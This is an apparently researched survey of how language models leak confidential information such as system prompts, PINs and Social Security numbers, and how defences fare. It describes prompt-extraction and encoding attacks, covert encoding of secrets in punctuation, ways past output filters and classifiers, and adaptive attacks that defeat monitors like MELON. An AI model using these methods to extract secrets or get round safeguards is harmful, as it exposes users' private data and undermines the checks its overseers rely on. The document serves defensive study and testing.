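Fairoze and colleagues found good evidence that protecting a number makes it detectable. When they put other numbers of the same length in the context, the decoder recovered only the protected one. Across the eight models, those that avoided their secret more also tended to leak more. This pattern comes mainly from the difference between models that leak and models that don't. Opus, however, leaked more than GPT-5.4 despite avoiding its secret less.

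Stronger wording often made the leak worse. For Opus, the decoder got 64% of the digits right when the prompt contained a long confidentiality policy, but 5% when it contained a short request to keep the number private. For Gemini, it got 66% to 71% right whatever the wording. The short request may still be unsafe, because the researchers had trained the decoder on replies to a different instruction, and one trained on replies to the short request might do better.

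### Models that resisted and leaks without numbers

The decoder never beat chance on four-digit secrets from Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. These models wrote their secrets about as often as other numbers, which can be safer than never writing them, because avoiding a number can reveal that it is the secret.

Even so, one of these models leaked in another test. Fairoze and colleagues gave six of the models a one-digit secret and 178 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. They deleted every digit from the replies before the decoder read them. The best decoder still identified the secret 61% of the time for Opus and 26% for GPT-5.4 nano, compared with 10% by chance. For some models, the length of the reply was one of the clues. A secret therefore affects replies in other ways besides making the model avoid numbers, although each figure comes from only 80 trials.

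The researchers also tested whether Opus's replies revealed which facts about a user were in its context. For each of 15 facts, a decoder read replies such as work e-mails and guessed whether Opus had received that fact. It detected 64% of the present facts but also wrongly reported about 32% of the absent ones. With false alarms limited to 2.4%, it detected 14%, compared with 8% for a language model that looked only for explicit mentions. The improvement is modest, and all the facts came from a single invented user.

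### What the attacker needs to know

The attacker must know or guess which model the assistant uses, since a decoder trained on one model works only partly on others. They must also know how many digits the secret has. The assistant's instructions must mark the number as confidential, because a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid. The attacker doesn't need the exact system prompt.

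Training the decoder for the adapted four-digit attack on Opus took 200,000 requests and cost about $5,000. That is too much to spend on one person's PIN, but an attacker can use the same decoder against every user of the model. The company that runs the model could notice the training requests, but the person whose secret is at risk would not see them. For two-digit secrets, the full set of training requests cost $134 for Opus and $7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

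### When the attacker shapes the output

Fairoze and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the attacker told the model to encode the secret. The model acted as a personal assistant whose notes about the user included an invented nine-digit Social Security number. The researchers trained another language model to write a disguised instruction that made the assistant encode the first digit in the punctuation of its reply. In a second message, the attacker asked for the remaining digits in the same form.

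This recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model revealed the number when the researchers asked for it directly. Gemini never wrote it in plain text, but in 69 of its 70 trials Claude did so before encoding it, so a filter that searches for the number could have caught most of Claude's leaks.

The experiment shows that a model can follow an instruction to hide a secret in its reply. It is not evidence that ordinary replies leak Social Security numbers, because the attacker created the code and told the model to use it.

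### Refusals that reveal the answer

Fairoze and colleagues collected their main results in April 2026, so those results don't cover models released since September. Otroshi Shahreza tested several older open models and a newer model, Apertus v1.5, whose technical report came out in October 2026.

Some of the questions asked for a fact derived from another person's record, such as whether that person had a mental-health diagnosis. To check whether the answers depended on the record, the test repeated each question with one detail altered to change the correct answer. Apertus 8B got both versions right in 26% of pairs without reasoning and 91% with reasoning, because it then looked up the detail and worked out the answer.

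Even a refusal can reveal information about a person's record. When Qwen3 32B reasoned before answering, it refused the mental-health question for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of people without one. It answered "no" for most of the others without a diagnosis. If half of the people have a diagnosis, a refusal raises the chance that a person has one from 50% to 75%. The model checked the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse. To avoid this leak, it would have to refuse equally often whether or not the record contained a diagnosis.

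## 2023–2026: What instructions, filters and removal each achieve

A developer can try to protect a secret by telling the model not to reveal it, by filtering the model's inputs and outputs, or by never giving it to the model. An instruction works only if the model obeys it. A model that never receives a password can't reveal it, but it can't use the password either.

### Secrecy instructions in public contests

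The largest tests of secrecy instructions are games. In Gandalf, which the security company Lakera put online in May 2023, a model holds a password that the player must extract and type in to reach the next level, so nobody has to judge whether a reply counts as a leak. More than a million people have played, sending over 40 million prompts and guesses.

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, ran a randomised version with 15,448 players and three OpenAI models. The first level had no secrecy instruction and the second had a short one. Players then faced three stronger defences in random order. One added a filter that searched for certain words, another called the model a second time to judge whether the player was attacking, and the third used a longer, more detailed instruction. The last level combined all three.

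Everyone who played the last level, which combined these defences, had already beaten each one separately. The combination was much harder, and only 2.9% to 6.4% of those who tried it got the password, depending on the task the developers had given the model. But these are shares of players, some of whom may have given up out of boredom, and one success is enough to expose a secret. If 100 people try to extract the same secret and each independently has a 2.9% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 95%.

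The longer instruction also made replies to ordinary requests noticeably shorter and changed their content, even when the model refused nothing. A developer who counts only refusals would miss these side effects.

In the game Tensor Trust, players write both attacks and defences. Each player has a bank account guarded by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and writes instructions meant to make the model say "access granted" only to someone who enters a secret code. Other players try to rob the account. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) published 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences from the game, and identified 2,326 different attacks that had probably extracted a code.

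They then built a test from 569 pairs of attacks and defences, and ran it on other models. They also checked how often each model accepted the correct code.

| Model | Attacks that did not reveal the code | Correct codes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 89.5% |
| Claude 2.0 | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.9% | 17.4% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 33.3% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 18.1% | 51.6% |

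The researchers kept only attacks that had worked on at least two of three reference models, so the first column doesn't show how often ordinary attacks fail. The second column helps explain some of the results in the first. Llama 2 7B kept more codes secret than Llama 2 70B did, partly because the smaller model refused almost everything, including the correct code. The larger model often gave away parts of its instructions while politely explaining why it couldn't help.

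Attackers faced their hardest contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning, because teams could protect their secrets with filters as well as instructions. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that 163 teams registered and 39 of them submitted 72 defences. The organisers accepted 44, after rejecting those that made the model worse at unrelated tasks. Each defence guarded a six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B.

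Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, but they succeeded in only about 4% of the 137,063 recorded conversations. Persistence within a conversation seems to have helped. About 15% of the successful conversations had four or more messages from the attacker, compared with 6% of the unsuccessful ones.

The three winning defences all put false secrets in the system prompt, so that a model under attack would reveal one of those instead of the real secret. This worked until attackers noticed that they kept getting the same strings. They then told the model to ignore those strings and kept trying until the real secret appeared. Decoys that changed every time would have been harder to rule out.

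These contests used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models follow instructions better, but when Zheng and colleagues gave four of them a plain secrecy instruction in 2026, the extracted prompts were only 6% less similar to the originals. Such an instruction is easy to add and stops the model from answering casual questions about the text, but it can't guarantee secrecy because the model can always produce the forbidden text.

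### Filters that look for the secret's text

The simplest output filter searches each reply for the secret and blocks any reply that contains it. This catches every exact copy, even when an attacker has fully overcome the model's instructions. A translation, an encoded version or a hint gets through because it contains different characters. In one Tensor Trust case, the access code was "Croatia" and the model told the attacker to name the team that lost the 2018 World Cup final.

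Developers can ask a second language model whether a reply gives the secret away. Toyer and colleagues tested this on 230 examples, in which most of the leaks were indirect. GPT-4 caught 84% of the leaks and was right 97% of the time when it reported one. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught only 13%. The examples came from existing attacks on a different model, so nobody had written them to fool the checker.

At SaTML, teams also tried to stop attackers from copying case-sensitive secrets by changing capital letters in the output. Attackers responded by having the model describe each character separately, including whether it was a capital. Some also used the filters to check their guesses. If a system replies differently when its output contains the true secret, for example by visibly blocking the reply, an attacker can tell the real secret from a decoy without using up an official guess.

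Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (April 2026) measured how readily models convert a secret into another form in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*. They began with 80 system prompts containing sensitive details such as keys, and kept 46 that the models protected when asked directly. They then requested these prompts in various formats and codes, and another model judged whether each reply leaked anything.

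The researchers also had a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt to state the secrecy rules more explicitly, then repeated the test. The table compares TOML, a format for program settings, with Base64, the letter-and-digit code Cywiński and colleagues used for their hidden instructions.

| Model | TOML, original prompt | TOML, rewritten prompt | Base64, original prompt | Base64, rewritten prompt |
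|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.3% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87.0% | 28.3% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.0% | 60.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 80.0% | 56.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 75.9% | 10.3% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 6.5% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 52.9% | 8.8% | 26.5% | 0% |

The high TOML leak rates are evidence against relying on refusals, but they don't show that a text filter would fail. A TOML file usually contains the key unchanged, so a filter could find it. Base64 would get past the same filter, but the models leaked far less that way. A few other codes would also get past it, and the models still leaked often. Phi leaked in 63.3% of cases when asked to shift every letter by 13 places, and GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked in 58.7% when asked for Pig Latin. A developer can add a rule for each of these codes, but can't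 list every code a model can follow.

Rewriting the prompt takes little effort and helped most models a lot. However, Sahu and colleagues repeated the original requests without revising them to suit the new prompts. They also found that adding a single word to a request could greatly increase leakage, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these tests did. The percentages for Mistral, Phi and Granite are based on 29 to 34 system prompts rather than 46, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

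### Watching the whole conversation

An attacker can spread a request over many messages that look harmless individually. AdvGuard, which Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, tries to detect this from the user's messages alone, in three stages:

1. A small trained classifier scores each message and blocks obvious attempts to get the system prompt.
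2. If a message passes, the program links it to the most similar earlier message in the session, provided the two are similar enough. Repeated rewordings of one request build up into a cluster.
3. If a cluster has unusually strong links, a neural network trained on the shapes of such clusters decides whether it looks like an attack or like ordinary work, such as someone revising a letter.

AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of attacks mixed with ordinary requests and raised false alarms on at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. PLeak and LeakAgent are automated attacks that use the model's replies to improve their next request. When run with AdvGuard in place, they recovered a complete prompt in at most 1% of cases and part of one in at most 9%.

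These are better tests than a fixed list of attacks, though neither program was designed to avoid forming clusters. AdvGuard treats each session separately, so an attacker who knows about it could use several accounts. Its designers exclude attacks that coordinate accounts or hide instructions in documents or e-mails. AdvGuard also never examines the model's replies, so it can't tell whether a leak has happened. Nayan and colleagues state that lower measured leakage doesn't prove confidentiality.

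With a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, AdvGuard would also block many innocent requests on a busy service. If one request in a thousand belongs to an attack, it would block about 34 innocent requests for each hostile one.

A cruder approach is to end a session after several suspicious messages. Pfister and colleagues analysed Gandalf attacks that had got past all three of their filters and instructions. Ending the session after three blocked messages would have stopped 75% of them, because most of these attackers had triggered a defence before finding a prompt that worked. The limit also locks out honest users whose questions resemble attacks.

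### Classifiers for a whole subject

When developers want to withhold a body of knowledge, such as how to make chemical weapons, there is no single text to search for. Anthropic trains separate language models to recognise the subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. A language model uses the list to write many examples of harmless and harmful conversations, and other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise them. The researchers train one classifier on this material to check the user's message and another to check the answer. The second classifier rescores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

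Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to nearly all of ten forbidden questions. The attackers spent over 3,000 hours by the researchers' estimate. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though some extracted harmful information.

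The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests for normal use. A later version raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts written by a program, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the stricter prototype, so they are not direct evidence of how well the later version resists attack.

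*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers later broke classifiers of this type. Some scattered a forbidden question through a longer harmless text and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in substitute words, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier without access to the question. The paper's new design therefore evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it.

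The researchers used eight forbidden questions to compare several versions. They counted a breach as serious if a single method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Attack queries | Serious breaches | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
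| Cheap check first, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

The improvement from the first row to the second is uncertain. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four serious breaches, and two or fewer would occur by chance roughly one time in five. The time needed to find a complete method also rose from an average of 27 hours to 100, but the second figure comes from a single case. Experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

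The final version adds a first check that takes very little compute and uses the guarded model's internal states. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a way to make the system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. A company that only has API access to a model can't build this check itself, because it can't see the model's internal states.

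Attackers who get past a classifier often get worse answers from the model. Two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. This loss of accuracy protects a long technical procedure, where one wrong step can ruin the result. It protects a password much less, because a disguised reply needs to get only a few characters right.

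Stopping universal jailbreaks is also a better goal for preventing weapons development than for protecting secrets. Someone trying to build a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions, so this defense is useful even if a few answers get out, but a single answer is enough to reveal a customer's address. A classifier for forbidden subjects would also have no reason to block the lists of random numbers from which Fairoze and colleagues recovered secrets.

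### Replacing the prompt

A company may care more about whether a competitor can use its system prompt than about whether the model reveals it. *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the original prompt with a proxy, optimised so that the model still does its task well but the text an attacker extracts is useless for reproducing the task and contains none of the sensitive details.

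Across 264 combinations of model and system prompt, ProxyPrompt protected 94.70% from extraction attacks, compared with 42.80% for the next-best defence. This is the best result for any system-prompt defence described so far, but it covers extraction attacks in general, with no separate figure for attacks designed to defeat the proxy. It should therefore be compared with the leak rates that Evertz and colleagues measured before they adapted their attack, not after.

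A proxy has to preserve the model's behaviour to be useful, so an attacker who knows about it could ignore its text and work backwards from the model's answers, as output2prompt and T-GPS do. A company could test for this by running such a method against both the original prompt and the proxy. If the reconstructions work equally well, the proxy hides the prompt's wording but doesn't stop an attacker from copying the product.

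### Secrets that the model never receives

OWASP's 2025 list of the main security risks in language-model applications has an entry on system prompt leakage. It advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. They should keep passwords and other credentials out of it, and should not let the model decide who may do what. On this view, if a leaked prompt causes serious harm, the developer's mistake was putting the harmful part in the prompt. In August 2026 OWASP widened the entry to "Hidden Context Exposure". The same reasoning applies to retrieved documents, stored memories and tool output, since a model can repeat any text in its context.

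Suppose a shop's chatbot needs to look up orders. In a badly designed version, the system prompt contains the database password and an instruction to show customers only their own orders. In a better version, the model can only request an order by number from a separate program. That program holds the password, identifies the customer from the login, and returns only that customer's orders, even if the customer persuades the model to request someone else's.

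This protects the password completely as long as the program never returns it, and it protects other customers' orders to the same degree as an ordinary website. No prompt can change this, because the check doesn't depend on the model. The approach mostly requires extra engineering, and it makes the chatbot somewhat less flexible. For example, a chatbot that can't read other people's orders can't detect that fifty customers have the same complaint, unless the developer provides a tool that returns only the total.

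Access checks don't help when the model has legitimate access to the data. The assistant that Evertz and colleagues attacked had its owner's permission to read the file with the secret key and to send e-mail, so the attacker only had to get it to read the file and then e-mail the key.

### Controlling where information can go

*Information-flow control* deals with this problem by labeling each piece of data with its source and who may see it. Ordinary software passes the labels on to anything computed from the data and checks them before information leaves the system.

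*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies this to assistants in a system called CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the e-mails and documents and extracts the values the program needs. Separate software runs the program, tracks the labels and checks every action against a set of rules.

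In the attack on Google Drive, the user asked for a summary of an e-mail, so the program would have no step that searches for files. The hostile e-mail couldn't add one, because the model that reads it doesn't write the program. Even if the user had asked for the file, the rules could stop the software from sending its contents to a stranger.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for assistants, compared with 84% for the same kind of assistant without protection. This is a modest loss for a guarantee that holds whatever an e-mail contains. But the guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, which somebody has to write for every tool. If the rules are too strict, the user has to approve many actions and may stop reading the requests. Labels can also miss indirect leaks. If an assistant sends a message only when a medical test is positive, the message's arrival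 reveals the result even though the message contains no private data.

### Adding randomness to the answers

Some systems exist to answer questions from private records, such as what patients with a certain illness commonly report. Differential privacy can limit how much any one record affects the answer. In one common design, many copies of the model each read a different record and score the possible next tokens. The software averages the scores and picks a token at random, favouring higher scores.

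Suppose that changing one record can move any token's average score by at most Δ. With the usual way of turning scores into probabilities at temperature T, the probability of any token then changes by at most a factor of

e^(2Δ/T)

For an answer of 200 tokens, the factors multiply to e^(400Δ/T). To keep this product to at most e, or about 2.7, at the usual temperature of 1, Δ can be at most 1/400. If a record can change the scores of its own copy by up to 10, the software has to average across at least 4,000 records. More careful accounting reduces this number, but an answer based on a handful of records would still have to be mostly noise.

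*Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (Tang, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses private records once, to generate a few artificial examples with differential privacy, and puts only those examples in the prompt. Users can then ask any number of questions without using up more of the privacy limit, because the model no longer has access to the real records.

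Differential privacy suits facts about individuals in a large group, where the useful answer barely depends on any one person. It can't hide a fact that appears in most of the records. It is also no use for a system prompt, because there is only one prompt and the developer wants it to have a large effect on every answer.

### Training a model to forget

If the secret is in the weights, changing the context won't remove it. *Unlearning* means training a model further so that it loses particular knowledge, usually by making correct answers less likely or by scrambling the model's internal states when the subject comes up. Retraining from scratch without the material would be more thorough, but is usually far too expensive for a large model.

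An early unlearning project tried to make an open Llama 2 model forget the *Harry Potter* books. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch and colleagues, 2024) found that the model seemed unfamiliar with the books when given the kind of prompt its creators had used to test it, but answered ordinary questions about them roughly as well as the original model did. It had also become worse at related subjects, so the unlearning had made it somewhat less useful without removing most of the knowledge.

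A model that answers wrongly after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it. To find out which, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as unrelated people's birthdays. They had a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Retraining restored 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning. Since it couldn't have taught the model the tested facts, the weights must still have held most of them.

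Even rounding a model's weights can bring back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. People often round weights to fewer digits so that a model fits on a smaller computer. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after rounding to four binary digits per weight. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten subject. Unlearning had probably changed the weights so little that rounding mostly undid it.

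Retraining and rounding require access to the weights, so these results matter most for open models. A person who can only send messages to a company's model has fewer ways to recover what it has unlearned. Against that person, unlearning may work much like training the model to refuse, with the same uncertainty about whether an untried prompt could extract the information.

### Leaving facts out of the training data

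A developer can avoid the problem by removing the material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used automatic methods to filter out training text containing knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject but did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

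The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much training as earlier methods of protecting a finished model could withstand. This is what one would expect if the knowledge was absent, because a filtered model would have to learn the subject, whereas an unlearned model only has to recover what it still contains.

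Filtering the training data is the strongest protection for information in the weights, because a prompt can't bring out a fact that the model neither stored nor can work out. But only the original developer can do it, and must decide what to remove before training. Legitimate users, including people who work on vaccines, lose the knowledge too. The filter also has to recognise the material in all its forms, a difficulty that output filters also have with paraphrases. Filtering can still keep a model from learning a broad technical subject if it misses a few pages, but a single missed page may be enough to expose a private phone number, since GPT-2 reproduced some passages that appeared in only one training document.

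*Deep Ignorance* found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example from a search tool. A developer who gives such a model access to the web therefore also has to control what the search returns.

A model may also work out what its developer removed. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The training text never identified the city, but the trained model could say it was Paris without writing out any reasoning. To remove a fact reliably, a developer would have to find every combination of other facts that implies it.

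## What a developer would have to show to claim that no prompt works

A developer who leaves a secret where the model can use it may hire people to try to extract it. If they all fail, the developer may want to claim that no prompt works. One successful prompt would refute that claim, but failed attempts can't prove it because there are far too many possible prompts to try. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, prompts of fifty tokens, and many models accept prompts thousands of times longer.

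People can prove a claim that covers more cases than anyone could check. For example, a programmer can prove that a program never prints a certain file by showing that the program never opens it. The same reasoning works for a chatbot if the secret never reaches the model. But if the model has the secret, nobody knows how to work out from its weights everything it might write, so the developer has to rely on tests, which can support only narrower claims.

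### What the claim has to specify

Taken literally, "no prompt works" is false of almost any chatbot, because a prompt that already contains the secret can make the model repeat it. Before anyone can test the claim, the developer has to specify:

- The information. "The system prompt" could mean its exact text, any one of its rules, or a key that appears in it.
- What counts as success. Kaneko and Baldwin counted a system prompt as extracted if the output scored at least 0.80 out of 1 for wording shared in the same order. A reply that gives only the password from a long prompt would score close to zero.
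- The attacker's access, such as text only, token probabilities, prefills or the weights.
- The attacker's budget, including money, time, computing power, accounts and number of attempts.
- What the attacker already knows. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how the defence works.
- The system. Customers use a model together with its instructions, filters, tools and account checks, and the same model may behave differently on a website and through an API.
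- The period. Companies change and withdraw models often. Fairoze and colleagues had to leave Grok out of their later experiments because on May 15, 2026, xAI retired both of the models they had tested.

Changing just one of these can reverse a result. Fairoze and colleagues' decoder did no better than chance on four-digit secrets from Grok 4.1 Fast but identified one-digit secrets from the same model 99% of the time.

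### Four claims of rising strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| We tried to extract the secret and failed | A record of who tried, how, and for how long | Someone tries something else |
| Extraction costs at least a stated amount | A proof, or good reason to think the testers were better than any likely attacker | Someone finds a cheaper method or shares one |
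| Attempts of a stated kind succeed at most at a stated rate | A random sample of such attempts and a reliable way to recognise success | Attackers make attempts of another kind |
| The output does not depend on the secret | An argument from the system's design, checked by swapping one secret for another | The argument contains a mistake, or the secret leaks outside the system |

Only the last claim covers every prompt. If it is true, an attacker can do no better than someone who guesses without using the system.

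It is hard to establish the minimum effort an attack requires. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. This is progress, but an attack that takes five hours shows only that people with those skills need at most five hours, and somebody else may know a faster way.

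A mathematical proof could give a true minimum for the number of replies an attacker needs to extract a secret. Kaneko and Baldwin's formulas do this in principle, but they require knowing the largest amount of information that any question could draw out. The researchers could measure only the attacks they ran, and their three estimation methods all give lower limits on the leakage. If the leakage estimate is too low, the calculated minimum is too high. For a random twenty-character password, an estimate of 0.01 bit per reply when the true figure is 0.5 would make the minimum about fifty times too high.

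### What 3,000 failures prove

Suppose a tester makes 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the success rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The tester can therefore rule out success rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence. After n attempts without a success, the limit is roughly 3/n.

A success rate of 0.1% is not very reassuring for a public chatbot. Over 10,000 attempts, an average of ten would succeed, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995%. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate would have to be about one in a million, and a developer would need about three million failed attempts to show this.

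The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a tester paraphrases each of 30 ideas 100 times, and the versions of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 30 attempts than to 3,000, and 30 failures rule out only success rates above about 10%.

The tester must also detect every successful extraction. In Toyer and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 Turbo detected only 13% of the leaks. With that detection rate, 3,000 attempts with no detected leak would rule out only leak rates above about 0.8%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that automatic judges are also models that an attack can fool, so they checked all of their successful attacks by hand.

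Testers and attackers choose prompts differently, and more attempts of the same kind can't fix that. The 0.1% limit applies to prompts from the tester's own source, such as a list of known attacks or a program that writes variations. An attacker looks for the best prompt, not a typical one. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the tester's prompts works every time. The average success rate is 0.01%, well below the limit, and the tester has a 74% chance of missing the prompt in 3,000 attempts. But an attacker who finds it can reuse it every time, and so can anyone who reads about it online.

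### Forecasts from failed attempts

Most tests record only whether an attempt succeeded, not how likely it was to succeed. A failed prompt that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working is more worrying than one that had a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used these probabilities from a small sample of prompts to predict how well the best prompt in a much larger set would work.

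They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted output its *elicitation probability*. The forecast has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in the sample, and keep the ten highest.
2. Convert each of these probabilities p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts.

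The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually high or low values. If the best prompt's probability is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts should multiply the exponent by the same factor. For example, if the best prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the best in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the factor is 0.8. The best prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻³·², and the best in 100,000 should have 10⁻²·⁵⁶, or about 0.3%.

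To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that a model would answer with a particular harmful sentence. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they predicted the highest probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

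Measuring how likely a model is to produce one exact sentence takes little compute but misses answers with different wording. In a smaller experiment, the researchers instead sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords, and the forecasts were still fairly accurate. They also found that a harmful answer can become likely across many weak prompts, even when no single prompt works often.

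With this method, a developer can make a claim about far more attempts than anyone has tested. But the claim depends on only ten prompts from the sample and assumes that later prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their prompts in response to the model.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues studied such attackers by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are hostile instructions in material that an assistant reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Researchers commonly test such defences on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general attack program not adjusted to the defence.

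In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes some prompts, scores the results and uses the most promising ones to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in several ways. One program used the target model's weights to calculate which changes would help, another trained a language model to write better attacks, and a third had a language model make small changes to the best prompts so far. They also held an online contest with over 500 participants.

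| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt that a program has optimised | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
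| PIGuard | Has a separate model look for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

On a standard list of attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Those figures were accurate for the listed attacks but were very weak evidence of how well new ones would work.

The attack on MELON shows how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the hostile text rather than the user. A search for attacks that did not use this information succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers gave the attacking model a description of how MELON works, it wrote instructions that took effect only if the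 assistant was not summarising, and success rose to 95%.

In a selected set of cases, human attackers as a group always succeeded, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The amounts of effort were not equal, but a developer who has tested only with programs should expect people to find more prompts that work.

Readers can't use the percentages to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one on its own set of tasks. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, against the separate detectors, the detector's confidence score, which an ordinary customer may not see. The study therefore shows that someone can break these defences, but not how little computing power and information they would need. It also tested harmful answers and hijacked assistants more than secrecy, although some of the defences rely on instructions, as many attempts to protect system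 prompts do.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust. The best evidence a test can give is that skilled people tried as hard as they could to break the defence and failed. In a newer case study, published in November 2026, the AI Security Institute describes how the choice of attack strategy can make tests of AI monitoring systems misleading.

### Checking that the search could have succeeded

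A failed attack is evidence that a defence works only if the same attack succeeds without the defence. A developer can check this with a *positive control*, which is a test on a case known to contain the secret. The simplest is to turn the defence off and repeat the attack.

Another control is to test the method on models with planted secrets. If it finds 20 out of 20, the tester can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of secrets of that kind, because 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. In Cywiński and colleagues' experiment, the many-shot prompt led to the taboo word only 1.5% of the time, so a tester who uses that prompt on another model and finds nothing has learned almost nothing.

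The control also has to resemble the real secret, because the method that works best on one kind of secret may not work best on another. Casademunt and colleagues used 90 questions about China, which make a good control for facts that a model misstates but not for facts that it always refuses to discuss. For facts of the second kind, they expect the best method to be *abliteration*, which edits the weights to remove a pattern in the model's internal states that is associated with refusing. They think it would largely remove the censorship, but they did not test this.

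No practical search can find certain secrets, such as the passwords of Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models. A tester who includes such a model as a control learns that the search misses this kind of trigger, and can say so in the claim.

### Testers with a reason to succeed

A developer's own employees may not try very hard to find a flaw that would delay a product. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests hiring contractors with a record of getting past safeguards. They would receive a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with their success, and could not own shares in the developer. A public contest would pay only for successes. Contractors who did much worse than the others would lose their places, so nobody could collect the wage without trying.

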